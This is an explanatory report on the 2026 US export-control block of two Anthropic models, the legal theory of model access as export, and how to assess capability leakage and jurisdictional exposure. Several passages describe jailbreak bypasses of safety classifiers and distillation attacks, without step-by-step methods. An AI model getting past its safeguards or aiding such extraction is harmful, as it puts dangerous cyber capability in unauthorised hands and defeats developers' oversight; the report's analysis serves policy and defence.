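# Capability leakage and jurisdictional exposure: how to assess them when a frontier AI model is blocked over foreign access

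## The June 2026 block and the two questions it raised

Capability leakage is the spread of an AI model's abilities to people or organizations not meant to have them, through use, copying or theft. Jurisdictional exposure is the extent to which a model's files, users, hosts and staff are beyond the reach of the government that wants to control it, or within the reach of another. Both matter most for frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, because they can help with tasks few people can do unaided, such as breaking into computer networks.

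In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required the San Francisco AI company Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both off worldwide, and Commerce dropped the requirement 18 days later. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the requirement was the first export control to target specific AI models. For years, US controls had concentrated on the chips and tools behind AI. No US agency has published a method for deciding when such a block is justified, so anyone judging this block or a later one has to work out what to measure.

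### One model under two names

A model's abilities reside in its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. Anthropic's customers have only remote access. They send a prompt over the internet to the provider's servers, the model runs there, and an answer comes back. They never see the weights or the source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* relies heavily on this point in its legal analysis.

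Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic writes in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that they differ in their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Some safeguards are part of training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Others are separate from the model, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

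The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. The second model gains some of the first one's ability, and the developer never needs access to the first one's weights. Anthropic says it has already found large-scale attempts to distill its Claude models for the benefit of competitors in authoritarian countries.

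Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5, but with the safeguards lifted in some areas, especially cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a program it had started in April to let selected organizations look for flaws in important software. It also planned to give a few biology researchers access to the model with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on.

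In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions fell back to Opus 4.8, and the company says that in the rest Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. So most of the model's ability was open to the public from the first day, and the later dispute was about the small part held back. Only the safeguards protected that part. A bypass, which Anthropic and the press usually call a jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most bypasses unlock one narrow behavior, but a universal one makes the model act as though it had no safeguards, so anyone who had one would in effect be using Mythos 5 without permission. Any assessment of Fable 5 therefore has to include Mythos 5 as its worst case, even if nobody has reached that case yet.

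### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Less than three months earlier, it had judged a model of this class too disruptive for any existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and had approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

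At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a license to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties for exporting without one. This was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs the export rules, can use to tell a single company that it needs a license for a given export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Lawyers dispute whether the export rules cover remote access at all.

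In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk of diversion, which means the passing of a controlled item to a user or use that the license rules aim to prevent. He named the users as military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern, but did not explain how they would get hold of the models or what they would do with them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said that it had received no specific details and believed the cause was a reported bypass of Fable 5. Amazon researchers turned out to have found the bypass.

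The two parties describe the hours before the letter differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the administration's account. As Rozenshtein summarizes it, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding over a narrow bypass that exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It disabled both models for all customers that evening.

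Talks began immediately. By Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On Monday, Anthropic engineers were at the Commerce Department. On June 23, a customer sued to have the order struck down.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organizations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and agencies. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed blocked. On June 30 a third letter removed the license requirement for both models in return for commitments described in Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

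Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the US organizations approved on June 26 had access and that the company was still working with the government to extend it to its other partners, including foreign ones. Some users therefore regained access only some time after the legal control ended.

In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, what the order was based on. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler cited an evaluation of the risks of the model's dissemination and said that such assessments were the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate part of Commerce that tests AI models. Kessler did not explain what CAISI measured or what result would have been low enough to leave the models alone.

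### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

The letter restricted foreign access, but all users lost access to Fable 5, including US citizens in the United States. Anthropic says this happened because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

The letter's wording supports this. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian technology that also has military uses, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an entity not incorporated in the US. Anthropic and most of the press used the looser term "foreign nationals", which includes a French citizen with a green card, who is not a foreign person under the EAR. An internet or billing address suggests where a customer is but does not show their citizenship or immigration status.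 A Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle fell under the order. On a plain reading, so did a US citizen in Paris, because Lutnick had also covered exports to any destination.

Some users never deal with Anthropic directly. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that other firms build products on Anthropic's models and serve their own customers. Cloud companies also resell access. Amazon's cloud division said that Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Even a US business customer could give foreigners access, since it may employ them. The company that sued on June 23, for example, had staff in Canada. Anthropic had the same problem with its own foreign employees.

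The total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, as Reddie allows. But violations carried criminal penalties and the block began on a Friday evening, so it is hard to see what narrower step Anthropic could safely have taken that night. In his second letter, Lutnick took a narrower approach and approved whole organizations along with their foreign employees, but that required two weeks of negotiation and a list of names.

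### Leakage and exposure as separate questions

Capability leakage concerns which abilities, at what level, could end up with which people. Jurisdictional exposure concerns which parts of the system lie within which government's reach. It covers where the weights are stored, who runs the servers, where the users are and whose law binds the staff. The two are easy to confuse because a foreign user looks like a case of both. Two invented examples show the difference.

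Suppose a US company runs a model on US servers, with US staff, for US-registered customers only. Its safeguards are weak and it keeps no logs. One customer is a shell company that forwards thousands of prompts a day from a foreign laboratory and sends back the answers. Jurisdictional exposure is low because US courts can reach every server, employee and account, but capability leakage is high because the laboratory still gets the model's answers.

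Now suppose the company places a copy of the weights in a data center abroad, under a foreign operator, so that a dozen vetted power companies can look for flaws in their own control software. Leakage is low so far, because security is tight and the company reviews every session. But exposure is high, because the US government would struggle to make the operator switch the model off, and the local government could order the operator to hand over the weights.

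Exposure also depends on which government is assessing it. Keeping a model's weights on US servers benefits Washington, but it also means the US government can abruptly cut off a bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Seoul. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated by this dependence. When a government gains more control over a model, it usually increases everyone else's exposure.

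In the June case, the model's weights stayed in the US while its abilities were offered worldwide, which Reddie considers the basic difficulty in applying export rules to AI. Washington's exposure was therefore low from the weights and high from the users. Officials had also objected to one user of Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, over its links to China.

The reported trigger, however, was leakage. A bypass works as well from Ohio as from overseas, so restricting access by nationality reduces the number of people who can try it but doesn't fix the vulnerability. A better classifier fixes or reduces the vulnerability without changing who can use the model.

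The two models came back in different ways. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, so its jurisdictional exposure was the same on July 1 as on June 9. What had changed was that Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique and made promises to the government. For Mythos 5, Lutnick chose the users by name. This suggests that the decision depended on leakage for Fable 5 and on exposure for the first release of Mythos 5, though Lutnick wrote only of diversion risk, which covers both.

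### Four routes to a foreign actor

A model's abilities can reach foreign actors in four ways:

- **Use by foreign users:** someone abroad, or a foreign person in the US, sends prompts and gets the model's help directly.
- **Theft of weights:** an intruder or an insider copies the weights and runs the model on other computers.
- **Copying from answers:** another developer collects the model's answers in bulk and distills them into a model of its own.
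- **Bypass of safeguards:** a user with ordinary access gets help that the developer meant to block.

A bypass doesn't move anything across a border by itself, but it makes whatever a foreign user or a distiller can get more valuable. Theft makes a bypass largely unnecessary, because classifiers are separate systems and a thief who has only the weights can run the model without them. The only remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse.

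The routes also differ in what a shutdown can undo. When Anthropic switched the models off on June 12, it ended foreign use and all attempts at a bypass within hours. But if someone had already stolen the weights or collected enough answers to train on, the shutdown would not have undone it.

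## When access to a model counts as an export

Even if an assessment finds that a model's abilities are leaking abroad, the Commerce Department can use the EAR against the leak only if the EAR covers what is leaking. Its lawyers have to determine, in order, whether there is an item that the EAR covers, whether anyone has exported or released it, who receives it, and what the recipient will use it for. The answers differ for a model's weights, a single output from the model, and remote access to the running model. Lutnick's June letter did not separate the three, and much of the legal criticism starts from that omission.

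### Whether there is an item

The EAR covers goods, software and technology. Under its parent statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use another item. BIS keeps a list of items that need a license for certain destinations or uses, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Items not on the list can still fall under the EAR, but most can be exported without a license.

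A model's weights fit this scheme best. They are a file that someone can copy and send, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the bureau's control list. Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered closed models that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train. Even this rule controlled the weights and not the use of a model, so it did not cover a foreigner typing questions into a chat window.

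The rule remained legally in effect until BIS formally repealed it in November 2026, although Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both wrote in June 2026 that the Trump administration had already rescinded it. Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. But a month before the order, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had not taken the steps that a repeal requires. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the United States still had a list entry for closed model weights, but its enforcement staff had instructions to ignore it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the November repeal also removed that entry, ECCN 4E091.

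Lutnick instead required a license for the two models by name. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone had AI models of this kind in mind. The firm's more serious objection is that a model counts as technology only if it is information needed for some other item under the EAR, and Lutnick never identified that item.

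The EAR also exempts published software, which under 15 C.F.R. 734.7 includes widely disseminated software, and according to Harvard Law Review this gave Anthropic a plausible defense. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the general public for three days before the letter came. That is awkward for Commerce, because if answering a prompt amounts to handing over the model, Anthropic had already handed Fable 5 to anyone who wanted it, and if it doesn't, there was no export to license. The argument doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use. A court might reject it for Fable 5 too, because no customer ever held a copy to pass on.

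### Whether anyone exports or releases it

Under the EAR, a company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the United States. It also makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The export is treated as going to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Both definitions are easy to apply to weights. If Anthropic copied a model's weights to a data center in Frankfurt, it would export them to Germany. If it let a French engineer on a US work visa handle the weights in San Francisco, it would probably make a deemed export to France. An order about weights alone would have mainly affected Anthropic's own foreign staff, since customers use the model without the weights leaving the provider's servers. Rozenshtein warns that such an order could have kept out some of the researchers needed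 to fix the problem, and that over the longer term US companies would find it very hard to keep foreign talent.

Remote access is much harder to classify as an export, and BIS had told companies for years that it was not one. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. It also took the view that a company does not export a program by letting foreigners use it on a US server, as long as they cannot download it and do not receive any code, license key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown counts three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on widely and which were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026.

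A foreign user of Fable 5 seems much like the users in those opinions, because they never receive the code or the weights. Only the last condition is open to doubt, since an answer might itself be controlled technology.

Harvard Law Review finds two further obstacles in the rules on deemed exports, which Commerce needs to reach foreigners inside the United States. The first is that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, as BIS explained in 2016. A brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access". The second is that the definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people mostly cannot read. It does so even though an expert can sometimes work back from object code to the readable source code that programmers write. A company may therefore give a foreign colleague in Seattle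 a complete working copy of a program in object code without making a deemed export, while a Fable 5 user in the same office gets no copy of the model at all.

Some members of Congress have also treated remote access as a gap in the law. The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the US House of Representatives passed on January 12, 2026, would add remote access to the 2018 statute as a separate activity alongside exports and transfers. It would apply when a foreign person uses a network to access an item under US jurisdiction from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition does not require anyone to be abroad, so it could cover a foreign engineer in Seattle using a model on a server in Virginia.

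That is close to what the June order tried to do. But Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would only authorize controls, which Commerce would still have to write. Commerce would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk behind any planned rule, how the rule would address it, and its possible economic effects.

The U.S. Senate's companion bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), went to the Banking Committee in December 2025. FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still calling for the change on June 25, almost two weeks into the block, in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

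The bill is weaker evidence of a gap in BIS's current power than critics suggest. They reason that Congress would otherwise have no need to grant the power, but legislators sometimes spell out a power to end an argument about it. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, says only that the 2018 Act does not "explicitly address" remote access. A bill that only one chamber has passed also cannot change what the earlier statute means.

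The advisory opinions are better evidence because BIS wrote them about its own regulations and companies built their businesses around them. An agency can change its reading of a rule, but one would expect it to announce the change and give reasons. Mayer Brown's impression is that Lutnick assumed he already had the power.

### The best case for the government

Commerce has two serious arguments for reaching ordinary users, and neither depends on the weights leaving the building.

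One argument for treating model access as an export is based on distillation. If a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train a model with similar abilities, then giving it access is a slow way of giving it the technology. Anthropic's warning that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models supports this argument. Harvard Law Review responds with the example of object code. BIS does not treat handing over object code as a deemed export, even though an expert can reverse engineer the program with enough work, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation alone should turn model access into a release.

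The comparison is imperfect because BIS wrote the object-code exclusion for one particular case, so other things from which someone might extract technology aren't necessarily exempt. The bigger problem for Commerce is that distillation justifies a much narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. Distillation takes a very large number of questions, which may justify requiring a license for bulk use or limiting how many answers one customer can collect. It doesn't justify requiring a license before a Canadian paralegal can ask for a summary of a contract.

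Rozenshtein raises the other argument, that a single answer can be controlled technology. The EAR covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks. Suppose a user abroad gets past the model's safeguards and receives working code for breaking into a power company's control systems, along with instructions for using it. The AI company has then sent both across a border to someone who can pass them on, even though the weights stayed in the United States. The old BIS opinions offer no protection, because they never covered foreigners who receive controlled technology.

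This is Commerce's better argument, but it too covers only part of what the order banned, because nearly all answers have nothing to do with controlled items. Harvard Law Review notes that the directive did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items they might help with, and that answers nobody has asked for yet are at most potential access. To justify banning all foreign use because of a few dangerous answers, Commerce would need to show that the ban was a necessary precaution because Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers. Rozenshtein makes the same point and adds that the two sides disagree about whether the safeguards could. The legal argument therefore also depends on measuring how often, and with how much effort, a foreign user can get an answer that the EAR would control.

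Mayer Brown similarly suggests a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS wanted to deal with the offensive material these models can produce and was not claiming jurisdiction over AI models in general. But on that reading, an exploit that is controlled technology when Fable 5 writes it should be controlled whichever model writes it. Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws in question, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. That is hard to reconcile with this reading, unless Commerce had evidence that Fable 5's answers were much more dangerous than those of other models.

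### Which recipients and which uses

Lutnick gave two legal grounds, and they answer the questions of recipient and use very differently.

The first is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act, which allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. This ground suits a worldwide order better because it concerns the technology rather than one group of users. An export control expert said in a Reuters story, carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn in June 2026, that Commerce had never used the power before. Commerce may also have to follow a set procedure to use it. Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process in the same section.

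The second ground is 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which explains why Lutnick wrote about diversion. It allows BIS to send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The rule applies to any item under the EAR, whether or not it is on a control list, but there must still be an item and an export.

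Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly sent letters of this general type to US makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, typically to require licenses for sales to particular Chinese customers that may have links to weapons of mass destruction. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign person in the world.

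Critics see a mismatch between a regulation about the military intelligence services of a few countries and a license requirement that covers civilians in countries such as Portugal. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual support to the fear of foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The order also ignored the distinction between nationalities that the deemed-export rules normally make. Under those rules, an engineer who left China and has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, but the June order restricted Canadians too.

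Commerce could answer that diversion means someone other than the first customer gets access. An intelligence service can work through a front company in a friendly country or use someone else's account. Since Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, a list of forbidden countries might have stopped very few of the people Lutnick was worried about.

That is a reasonable defense of a broad order for a few days, while the company works out how to check its users, but it is less convincing for this order. Anthropic already knew who its own employees were, so uncertainty about customers does not explain why the order covered employees. And a front company incorporated in Delaware is not a foreign person under the EAR, so a license requirement based on that term would have missed an obvious workaround.

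When Commerce began to relax the order, it still described giving a customer access to the model as exporting it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the June 26 letter, in which Lutnick said that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and exempted exports of Mythos 5, including deemed exports, to the approved organizations.

### Other powers, and the lawsuit that ended early

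Commerce might have done better under another law, but the alternatives also have problems. A Harvard Law Review essay considers the sanctions power, which the Treasury Department uses under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This power reaches further than the EAR in one respect, since US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Another alternative, an older executive order on communications technology, is aimed at imports. The essay concludes that no single set of rules squarely supports what Lutnick did.

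Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category in the EAR, once it has worked out which technical features make a model a concern. Developers would then know in advance what level of ability triggers a license requirement, information that was not in the June letter.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer whose litigation technology product relied on Fable 5, sued the United States in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). In Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States, No. 1:26-cv-02225, the company argued that it had a contractual right to use the model, that the directive went beyond the 2018 Act, and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. Legion asked the court to set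 the directive aside and forbid its enforcement.

The court never got that far because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic's models became available again, according to Legion's lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. One of them, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

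The suit therefore settled nothing about remote access. BIS could still send a similar letter, and the company that received it would have to choose, much as Anthropic did, between complying immediately and risking criminal penalties to test a theory that is doubted in most of the published legal analysis. A short block is also hard to challenge because the government can lift it before a judge rules.

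### How the November rule reaches remote use

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted some remote access to chips, rather than to models, by a different legal route. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced US chips had been able to rent time on the same chips in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, targets this practice by licensing the hardware.

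Suppose a US company wants to ship advanced chips to a data center in Norway. The chips are on the control list, and shipping them is plainly an export, which settles two of the four questions. Under the new rule, the shipper needs a license if it knows that the data center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company that logs in from Shanghai isn't exporting or importing anything, but its use of the chips is the reason the shipment needs a license.

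According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of combined computing speed. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 of them. Operators have to add up the chips in linked data centers, so they can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer among several small sites. If a data center in Norway buys its chips for local customers and later starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, that change of use can require a license. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

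BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", which seems fair for the chips. Selling them to a Chinese company already required a license, and renting them out can serve the same purpose. Wiley Rein writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on cloud access but does not overturn it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It gave Commerce a way to control remote use without calling it an export. This suggests that officials saw hardware as a safer basis for control, though it doesn't concede that the June theory was wrong.

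The method does not transfer well to a model like Fable 5, because BIS can attach a condition only to something that leaves the country or changes use abroad. When a company runs its model on US servers and sends answers overseas, the chips and the weights stay in the country. If the company moves a copy of the weights to a data center in Norway, it exports them, and BIS could in principle make a license depend on who will be able to use the model there. The US government therefore has more legal control over a model's remote users when the weights are abroad, but less physical control over the weights. The November rule also removed ECCN 4E091, the list entry that would have been the natural starting point.

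Some features of the rule would still be useful in a future order about models. A company can usually find out where a business customer has its headquarters far more easily than it can establish the nationality of every person who types a prompt. A volume threshold would suit distillation quite well, since a distiller needs a great many answers. It would do little about a bypass, because one answer containing a working exploit may be enough. An order meant to address both would need a volume limit for ordinary answers and a separate test of the safeguards for dangerous ones.

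### Where China's draft draws the line

China has proposed export controls of its own that do not cover remote access. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defense, core government affairs or key information infrastructure.

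AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying AI models overseas if they contain restricted technology, but excludes access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another over the internet. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) summarizes a fuller explanation from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. According to that explanation, foreigners may use a Chinese model through an API, a website or an app even if the model itself is subject to the controls, but Beijing wants oversight when a company transfers the technology, licenses it or installs it on servers abroad.

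This is nearly the line that BIS drew in its advisory opinions and that Lutnick crossed in June. Beijing had considered crossing it too. The News International's *Beijing wants to curb overseas access to China's leading AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had met with technology companies about possibly barring foreigners from the most advanced Chinese models. Beijing's retreat may have been partly commercial, since developers around the world had been turning to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones.

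The catalogue was still a proposal on October 29, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), although companies have had to register some transfers in advance since October 16. Officials present the revision as routine, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry says it is not aimed at any particular country. AsiaOne places it in the rivalry with Washington. These accounts are compatible, and the text of a final list would matter more than either.

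The Chinese draft concentrates on transfers of a model's abilities that a later shutdown cannot undo, but it leaves considerable room for other leaks. A foreign competitor could still collect answers through an API and train on them, and a foreign user could look for a bypass.

The catalogue may not stop many weights from leaving the country, either. By October 22, six days after the draft came out, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. Once a company publishes weights, anyone who downloads them can keep running the model, whatever the final catalogue prohibits.

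## Counting who can reach the model

On June 12 Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign persons, so it could not have cut off only them. An inventory of access lists everyone who can get answers from a model, what the provider knows about each of them, and how it knows. It would have shown how much of the model's use Anthropic could trace to a known person or company, though it would not have made the June order easy to follow.

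### Following each path to a person

The count starts with the names customers can use to call the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback behavior for anything that still pointed to the two models. Some business software adopts the latest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it.

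For each name, the provider lists the accounts that called the model over a period such as the last 30 days. It then traces each account outward until it identifies a person or can trace no further.

| Path to the model | What the provider usually knows | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Internet address, payment card, email address | At the account holder, whose nationality is unknown without a document |
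| Staff of a customer company | The employer, its address and, with some research, its owner | At the company, which knows its own staff |
| Product that calls the model in the background | The firm that built the product | At that firm, because its users never deal with the provider |
| Cloud platform | The cloud company, and the customer's account if the two companies share it | At the cloud account |
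| Reseller | The reseller, if it is an authorized one | At the reseller, or nowhere if it poses as an ordinary customer |
| The developer's own foreign staff | Employer, location and nationality, from personnel and visa records | At a named person |

The provider knows most about its own staff, who are also closest to the weights, and least about the users of other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig adds autonomous agents to the list, meaning AI programs that carry out long tasks without a person typing each request. An agent has no nationality, so the inventory has to record who started it and who receives the results.

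The facts in the middle column also differ in how reliable they are and how easily a provider can check them. A provider can easily look up the country of an internet address, and the result is usually right for honest customers, but people can route their traffic through another country. A payment card shows where a bank issued it, which is harder to fake but is only weak evidence of where the user lives. A provider can check an employer's name against a company register. Ownership is harder to check, since many registers list a company's directors but not the people who own it through a chain of holding companies.

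Nationality is the hardest to establish at scale because the provider has to ask for a document, and the document may not be enough. A French passport does not show whether its holder also has a green card, which would mean the holder is not a foreign person. Many driver's licenses don't show citizenship.

A provider can use the inventory to estimate the share of requests whose sender it can classify. For example, a hypothetical model gets 40% of its requests from direct accounts, 30% from staff of customer companies and 30% from products that call it in the background. The provider has documents for a tenth of the direct use. Half of the company use comes from firms that have certified the status of their staff. Nobody has checked the products' users. The provider can classify 4% + 15% + 0%, or 19%, of requests. Requiring documents from every direct user would raise the figure to 55%, leaving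 45% unclassified.

*The Off Switch*, a commentary by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, argues that the order would have affected far fewer people if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities, and that its respect for privacy left it unable to block users selectively. (The firm also wrote that there was no written order, which Lutnick's letter contradicts.) The argument is right about direct customers, since records of their citizenship would probably have let Anthropic keep many Americans connected. But those records would not have helped a US company whose product sends its own customers' questions to Fable 5, unless that company had also recorded its customers' citizenship.

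### Four tests of foreignness

Even a complete inventory needs a rule for deciding who counts as foreign. Four are in common use, and each looks at a different fact:

- **Location:** where the user is when the request is sent.
- **Nationality:** which country the user is a citizen of, sometimes with an exception for permanent residents.
- **Place of incorporation:** which country's law created the customer company.
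- **Ultimate ownership:** which country the company at the top of the ownership chain belongs to.

Lutnick's letter used the first three, through its wording on destinations and foreign persons. Anthropic's sales rules began with location. The company added ownership because, as it explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), businesses from countries where it does not sell, including China, kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Its rule now excludes organizations whose ownership puts them under the control of such a country, wherever they operate, including any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The November 2026 chip rule also uses headquarters and ultimate parents as criteria.

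Anthropic reasons that a parent company in an authoritarian country can be legally ordered to share data or work with the intelligence services, and that its foreign subsidiary will find it hard to resist, whatever the subsidiary's staff would prefer. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites the Financial Times as saying the change could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. According to The Decoder, the newspaper also pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore used to get around controls.

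The table applies the four tests to some customers. The first three are invented, and the fourth comes from a user's complaint in October 2026.

| Customer | Location | Nationality of the user | Incorporation | Ultimate owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm in Austin with a 60% owner in Shenzhen | US | US | US | China |
| Engineer on a work visa at a US-owned firm in Seattle | US | Canada | US | US |
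| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | China |
| Individual subscriber on a visa in New Zealand | New Zealand | Russia | None | None |

The Austin firm passes three tests and fails only on ownership. If Fable 5 had stayed available, the June order would have let the firm keep using it without a license, but not the engineer in Seattle. Anthropic's sales rule would exclude the firm and allow the engineer. If the concern is that a Chinese company could direct how the model is used, the sales rule addresses it much more closely than the order does.

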